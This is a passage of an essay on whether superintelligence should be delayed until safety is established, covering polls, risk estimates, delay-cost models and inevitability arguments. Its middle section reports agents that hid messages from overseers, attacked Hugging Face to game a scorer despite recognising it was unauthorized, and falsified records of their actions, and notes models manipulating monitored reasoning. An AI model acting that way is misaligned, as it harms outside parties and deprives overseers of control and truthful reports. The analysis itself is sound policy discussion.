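Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it proposes a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That is fair if developers can meet the conditions, but if nobody ever could, the effect would be the same as a ban. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the Statement gives no details of how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

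The institute released a poll at the same time. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The questionnaire defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents read that such systems might make scientific discoveries far beyond human reach and outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that many AI researchers believed they could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

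The headline figure of 64% "not bought in" combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with about 34% who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

Campaigners have reported these results with uneven accuracy. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), correctly describes the 64% as a combination, but Hardin's announcement attributes all of it to people who would wait for scientific agreement. The announcement also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone except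 the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so his 95% would include people who were unsure and people content to leave it to ordinary business.

Some of the opinions also look weakly held, because many respondents seem to have approved of most of the options the pollsters offered. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves advanced AI safe. But regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development.

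People who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were more cautious, with 72% of high scorers "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test itself may account for some of this gap, because it counted as correct the belief that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believed that would have had more reason to worry.

Later polls had similar results. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), another campaign document, includes a March survey of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% wanted a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. These results are compatible, since most Americans seem to want somebody to establish safety first, and far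 fewer want AI companies to stop forever.

### What the two conditions would require

"Scientific consensus" could mean that most experts agree, or that experts' average estimate of the risk is low. Suppose 90% of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the rest put it at 50%. Most experts then agree that the risk is low, but the average estimate is 5.9%, which regulators in other industries would find alarming. An adequate consensus would therefore need an agreed limit on the risk and an explanation of why the dissenters were wrong.

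The consensus would also have to be about a particular system and the people running it, because the Statement requires agreement that development "will be done safely", and that depends on staff following procedures as well as on sound design. Experts would need access to evidence that companies now keep secret, and some of them would need to have no financial interest in the answer.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a more exact standard than a vote. Whoever approves a system would first need a written safety argument based on evidence, with its simplifications stated and any disagreement with outside sources explained. The approver would then have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and would list whatever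 they still did not understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also warn that documents written by AI may look coherent when no human understands them, which would be a serious problem if developers relied on AI to write the safety argument for a superintelligence.

The first difficulty with "public buy-in" is deciding which public has to agree. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" and says that his institute did ask. It polled 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. A serious attempt would include many countries, put a definite proposal to people and give them time to hear the arguments. It would also let them change their minds while that could still affect the outcome.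 Respondents in the 2025 poll wanted international scientific organisations and government regulators to make the decision, and ranked the companies building the technology fourth.

Amodei writes that society must have a say "in how this technology is used" and that pacing would give people time to deliberate. Premise (2) requires more, because a public that can decide only how to use superintelligence has no say in whether to accept the risk of building it.

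### Estimates and admissions

Premise (3) is that nobody has yet shown that superintelligence can be expected to do good. Supporters often cite experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues report a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The share rose as high as 51% when the question was worded differently, though most respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% the same year. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

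These numbers are judgments that nobody can check against a record of past superintelligences. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor an established theory to derive them from. This is an equally good objection to claims to know that the risk is 10% and claims to know that it is 0.01%, and premise (2) requires the builders to know something like the latter.

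Developers' own statements are more useful here, because a company has little commercial reason to admit that it does not understand its product. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, or how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and that it seems unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. He reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

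He also reports progress and considers OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". A slower pace might be enough for him, but it would not by itself satisfy premise (2), because, as he describes it, knowledge of how the systems will behave is still missing.

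### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how well OpenAI, a leading developer, could predict and contain its own systems. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but on July 8 one of them found that it could leave messages for others in the directory names of a shared software store.

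Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

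The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were going beyond their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. Some also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

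OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team rebuilt the software store after an outage, which happened to erase an earlier message board. Testing resumed although the people in charge didn't understand what the board had been for. An alert on July 19 led staff to the agents' activity, about a week after the attack.

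The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make this kind of behavior more than 100 times rarer, and that its existing monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running. These findings suggest that the company already had the means to prevent the attack and did not use them. That is somewhat reassuring about the technology, but it counts against trusting developers to manage a more dangerous system, because safety depends on people using the safeguards they have. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) also reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

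The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers stand by their main conclusions despite these limits.

Nobody was hurt, and a superintelligence might behave quite differently from these agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he offers no measurement to support this forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Thierer's method of learning from mistakes worked here because this mistake left OpenAI and Hugging Face intact,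 and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards.

### The sceptics

Many critics think that catastrophe from AI is too speculative to justify any of this. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out three of their arguments as premises and conclusions. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the authors are not all neutral.)

One objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased systems and misinformation, while attracting investment and letting technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that this talk caused the investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. If the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it would not show whether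 superintelligence is safe.

Another argument holds that the danger comes from people who misuse AI or build it carelessly, rather than from the machines themselves. The events at OpenAI partly support this, since staff missed warnings and left monitors off. But premise (2) applies to a grave and irreversible harm whoever is to blame for it, and people with the same failings would be building the superintelligence.

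A more serious argument is that a dangerous AI would not appear overnight, so people would have many checkpoints at which to notice and intervene. OpenAI had several between May and July and missed most of them, but it eventually stopped the agents. Whether that record is encouraging depends on how much damage a system could do between the first missed checkpoint and a successful intervention. If recursive self-improvement leaves less time to intervene, people will need to act much faster than OpenAI did.

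The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The Hugging Face agents are slight evidence against her view. Several could state why the attack was wrong, and some of those took part anyway, so a system that understands a moral rule may still break it.

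Narayanan and Kapoor made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. In their view, even an extremely capable system can have little influence over the world unless people give it access and authority, and people usually demand a record of reliability first. They also think that familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes can keep people in control without a solution to alignment. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors, which they warn would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

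If they are right, premise (2) may not apply, because superintelligence would not threaten grave and irreversible harm to everyone. The events of July 2026 also seem to support their advice about monitoring. But their confidence depends heavily on adoption being slow, and the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on adoption. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, and its agents obtained access that nobody had decided to give them.

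## The cost and the value of delay

Even someone who accepts that superintelligence could kill everyone may object to waiting for proof that it is safe, because people will die in the meantime whom superintelligence might have saved. Nobody can say whether building it soon would do more good than harm without estimating the harm from delay.

### The promised benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

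The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder", as quoted by Fortune (2023). His examples of deaths that AI could prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. He also wrote that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

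Marc Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. "Murder" is too strong for a company that decides not to build something. A government that forbids everyone to build bears more responsibility, since blocking a rescue is usually worse than failing to attempt one. But it isn't murder to stop a rescuer whose method might kill the whole town. Andreessen's claim fails mainly because it covers any delay, and a delay that averts a catastrophe could save far more lives than are lost to it. Fortune made a similar reply at the time, asking about the lives AI could end and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. Preventing car crashes, at least, seems to depend more on better driving software than on superintelligence.

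The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the objection more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is like risky surgery for severe heart disease, not Russian roulette, because the patient might die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment.

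### The break-even for one year

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. Suppose superintelligence would end all these deaths, but launching it now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. Let m be the yearly death rate, p the risk that launching now would kill everyone, and d the amount by which a year of safety work would reduce p.

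If the launch happens now, a typical person survives it with probability 1 − p. If it happens in a year, they first have to live through the year, with probability 1 − m, and then survive the launch, with probability 1 − p + d. Waiting improves their chances if

(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p,

which is the same as d > (1 − p)m/(1 − m). With m at 0.0075 and p at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.0068. A year's delay therefore helps people now alive if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, from 10% to 9.3%. This is a fairly low bar because the year costs 62 million lives, while an immediate launch would cost 830 million on average.

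Delay is harder to justify when the risk is already small. If launching now carried a 1% risk, a year of safety work would have to remove three quarters of it. If the risk were below 0.75%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it made the launch perfectly safe. Longer delays also need larger reductions. If the risk started at 10%, a two-year delay would have to cut it by about 1.4 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by about 7. After 14 years, even a risk-free launch would leave people now alive no better off than launching today at 10% risk. The true limit is somewhat shorter because their death rate will rise as they age.

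All of this requires an estimate of d, and Amodei gives a reason to expect that d is above zero. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers build AI and how well societies govern them, so he rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

The inequality leaves out several things that could change the answer. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, cutting the risk of catastrophe by about a third of a percentage point would be enough to justify a year's delay. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if superintelligence could cure diseases but not ageing, they would lose fewer years by missing it than a child would lose in a catastrophe. But a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen during the wait, and superintelligence might have prevented it. The inequality also leaves out people not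 yet born, how long and how well survivors would live, whether anyone agreed to the risk, and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the length of life into account. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, and launching had a chance x of killing everyone, launching would increase people's life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

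But people can also launch later. In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and he calculates the delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
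|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays tend to be justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

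The results depend heavily on how people value their own futures. In the table, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. And if each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years. On these last assumptions, even with faster safety progress of 10% a year, anyone who launched at the model's best time would still knowingly take about a 21% risk of killing everyone.

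Bostrom also makes a simplification that favours haste. He sets the death rate before launch at 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. In reality the rate is 0.75% now, by his own figure for daily deaths, and will be much higher when today's young people are old. The deaths caused by a short delay are therefore less than a third of what he assumes. His formula for the best delay is

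t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula says to launch at once if m₀ is 2.5%. With m₀ at 0.75%, the best delay is nearly five years.

His practical advice is to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It comes from a more elaborate model in which safety work speeds up once a system with the abilities of AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his illustrations, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows further. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause after the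 system becomes available ranges from zero to 1.3 years, depending on the scenario.

Bostrom allows that the best date for superintelligence would be much later if people could live longer without it. If they became confident that other advances would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could expect no more deaths from waiting 50 years than from waiting less than 10 years now. Supporters of restraint therefore have a good reason to spend heavily on medical research and narrow medical AI, since every death these prevent reduces the harm of waiting.

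The best date also differs from person to person. Other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and the old and sick have less time to wait. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed. But whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for himself. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. An ageing chief executive could serve his own interests by launching too soon for everyone else.

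### How much risk faster growth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction this would justify. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption, or spending on goods and services, by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says his risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to show how the trade-off works.

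As people become richer, another 10% increase in consumption means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. In this model, they should stop using the AI once the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their ratio is roughly 6.

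How soon the ratio rises from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of the utility function, which describes how well-being u rises with consumption c. Jones uses a standard form,

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where ū is a constant and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case, because 10 divided by 2 is already less than 6.

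An example shows why γ matters so much. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū has to be 7 to match how Americans value their lives, so well-being today is 7 − 1 = 6. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone should risk 6 to gain 1 only if the chance of losing is below one in seven, or about 14%. In a second model, Jones accounts for ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would make people richer anyway, and this halves the limit to about 7%.

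In that second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, including a case in which AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
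| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists mostly use values above 1, at which wealth alone justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies much more risk because it doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does, so the case for haste rests mainly on medicine.

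The model also implies that people will disagree even if they accept the same estimate of the risk. Extra consumption is worth a great deal to a poor person, who may reasonably take a gamble that a rich person should refuse. But these limits come from comparing adopting now with never adopting. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing, and after a coding error was corrected in 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

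### People not yet born

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a "person-affecting" view, considering only the interests of people who already exist. On the discussion forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied to comments on the paper, saying he would not argue that this view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who could ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than 10 trillion people from ever living.

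Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years.

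Even if humanity stayed on Earth and could expect another 100,000 years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about 1,000 years of delay. For anyone who counts future people equally, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.7 percentage points to almost nothing.

Many people reject this way of counting. Those who are never born don't suffer from missing out on life, and it seems harsh to let millions of living people die for a tiny improvement in the prospects of people who may never exist. But the person-affecting view also implies, uncomfortably, that there is nothing wrong with everyone now alive deciding to have no children and letting humanity end, provided they don't mind. Anyone who gives future people some weight, but less than people now alive, should accept longer delays than those in Bostrom's 2026 table.

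Jones found an apparent exception. If people barely discount the future and AI halves the death rate, his model justifies a risk of up to 91%, even with γ at 3. This is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. But Jones is again comparing launching now with never launching. If waiting would make the launch safer, future generations could have the longer lives with less risk.

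### What the time is for

These calculations favour waiting only if somebody uses the time to make the launch safer. Amodei says the question about a pause was always what people would do with it, and that in 2023 there was no good answer. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't give a number, but if "greatly" meant halving a 10% risk, the benefit of a two-year delay would be more than three times the harm to people now alive.

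In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted governments to set up regulators, establish liability rules and fund safety research.

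Very little of that required a model that could deceive anyone. Amodei's own September 2026 plan consists of outside evaluators embedded in companies, common standards among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. People could have started on all three in 2023. An audited protocol might also have caught OpenAI's failure to run its monitors before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

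Some technical work was possible as well. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers published a method for finding interpretable features in a toy one-layer language model. By May 2024, they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is apt in a way he may not have intended, because biologists learned a lot about how human cells work by studying bacteria, though little about human psychology.

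Bostrom is more convincing about the failures that appear only in capable agents. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a swarm of agents would organise an attack, and rules written in 2023 might have concentrated on the wrong dangers. He adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. The six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter may also have been too short to set up a regulator. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

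People could use Amodei's argument every year to put off slowing down, because the next year's models will be more informative. Bostrom's advice to pause once AGI exists puts the pause almost as late as this reasoning allows. But the most informative model may also be the most dangerous one to study, and premise (2) requires the evidence before anyone builds the system. The right moment to slow down could also be easy to miss, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold suggest.

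Amodei also calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, researchers could keep learning from them for years after companies stopped building stronger ones. The best objection is that lessons from today's models may not apply to a superintelligence, and Pachocki doubts that OpenAI will soon understand generalization without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, safety work on existing models would reduce the risk more slowly, and a long halt would be harder to justify by the interests of people now alive. But developers would also be building superintelligence without knowing whether what they had learned still applied.

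A pause could even make things worse. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while companies hold off training new models, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends, and people would have had less chance to adapt to weaker systems. In that case d would be negative, and the year's delay would have led to 62 million deaths and left everyone else in more danger.

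## Inevitability: whether it will be built anyway

Safety researchers get extra time only if developers wait, and many people think developers never will. Premise (4) is that holding back is possible. Its opponents make the inevitability claim, which is that superintelligence is coming whatever any person, company or state decides.

Superintelligence could be prevented, because frontier AI takes engineers, money, chips and electricity, and nobody would build it if everyone who supplied them stopped. People who call it inevitable usually mean that too few people will decide to stop, or that their resolve will not last. That is a prediction about how people will behave, so what people have done with other tempting technologies is evidence.

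The prediction also needs a date. It could mean only that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, perhaps in 2300, if civilisation survives and research continues. Or it could mean that somebody will build it soon, by roughly the methods companies use today, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Only the second prediction conflicts with premise (4). Under the restraint argument, people should wait until they have met certain conditions, and a society that met them in 2300 and then built superintelligence would have done nothing wrong by that argument.

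### The completion conjecture

The best-known argument that people will eventually build superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. Bostrom argues that people may neglect a technology for a long time, but their instruments and general understanding keep improving until they can develop it with little effort or reach the same capability by another route.

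Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might continue doing science and still never develop a technology that they could have developed, as would happen under a permanent and successful ban on superintelligence.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives little support to the claim that superintelligence must come soon. It gives no dates, and Bostrom allows that people can get some capabilities earlier than others by choosing what to fund. It is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. A cure for cancer, for example, might come from narrow AI and ordinary biology, in which case the conjecture could hold for that capability without superintelligence. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it, though this is less reassuring when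 the owners of a system have to run it to find out what it does.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people often treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. This is a mistake if people use the time to make the launch safer, since even one year can then be worthwhile.

### The argument that it will be soon

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further than Bostrom in *The future of AI is already written*. They think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they are writing about AI that can replace all human workers rather than about superintelligence, but their argument would cover both.

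Some of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies.

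Simultaneous invention is good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person, but much weaker evidence that people cannot refrain from inventing something, because Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray were all trying to succeed. A list of such inventions also leaves out anything that nobody invented.

Barnett and colleagues then describe restrictions that failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government's attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Nuclear power is different, they argue, because countries that restrict it can burn coal or gas instead. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation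 has passed since it became feasible. They conclude that people cannot permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

Nuclear weapons are the main example for people who think superintelligence will be built anyway, but the record is mixed. The United States built the bomb as fast as it could, and the Soviet Union soon followed. However, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Several others, including Sweden and South Korea, began work on one and gave it up. Most countries have gone without an enormous military advantage, helped by inspections and by allies who promised to protect them. But this restraint came after the first bomb had been built, and if the first superintelligence is the dangerous one, similar restraint would come too late.

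Despite its title, most of the essay is compatible with premise (4), which requires only that people can delay superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues say that bans "will only delay the inevitable", and that people can choose whether to hasten it. They end by inviting software engineers to help hasten it, which would be pointless if nobody's choices affected the date.

Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also influence which technologies come first. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that companies are advancing much faster than international cooperation.

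### A prediction that fulfils itself

The belief that technology is unstoppable can help make it so, as the ethicist Bjørn Hofmann explains in *When means become ends* (2006). We hold people responsible only for what they could have done differently, so someone who believes that technology dictates their choices will feel less responsible for them and be less inclined to ask whether they should make or use it at all. More technology then comes into use without anyone assessing it, which looks like proof that nobody was in charge.

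Hofmann calls the belief in inevitability a dangerous illusion. He thinks people are responsible for a technology at every stage, from developing and manufacturing it to selling, buying and using it. His example is a debate over prenatal ultrasound. Opponents of routine screening argued that it would lead to abortions on grounds of sex or minor defects, and that nobody could restrict it once hospitals had adopted it. Hofmann replies that nothing about the machine stops people from deciding not to use it. But he also admits that, in many countries, ultrasound did spread to purposes other than those people had discussed and approved, which suggests that a trend can be very hard to stop even when people are responsible for it.

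The prediction that superintelligence will be built anyway can come true because people believe it. Suppose ten companies are developing superintelligence, and each would stop if it expected at least seven of the others to stop. If they all think superintelligence is inevitable, each expects the others to carry on, so all ten carry on. If they all expect the others to stop, all ten stop, even though the technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases.

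The prediction could still be true, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on may well be right. But when Alexandr Wang of Meta says that superintelligence "is arriving", he is partly describing his own plans, and unlike a journalist who wrote the same sentence, he could make the prediction less likely to come true by changing them. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), make the same point about influential people, whose belief that technology drives history "has real consequences" even if it is wrong.

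### OpenAI in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's public position on inevitability has changed. In early 2023, OpenAI said it did not believe it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop the development of AGI forever. That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". It gave four reasons: the benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it was falling every year, the number of developers was rising quickly, and it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". It added that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

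The falling cost of development and the growing number of developers are better evidence that superintelligence is inevitable than calling it part of the path we are on, which only repeats the claim. Both trends are also reasons to act early, while few organisations can afford to build it.

*ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* (Cuthbertson, 2023) overstated the claim. Three OpenAI leaders had written only that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. In the same post, they suggested that the world might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an international authority might inspect the largest projects. They thought tracking computing power and energy use gave some hope of making this work. An authority that could enforce such a limit would already have much of what it needed to enforce a halt.

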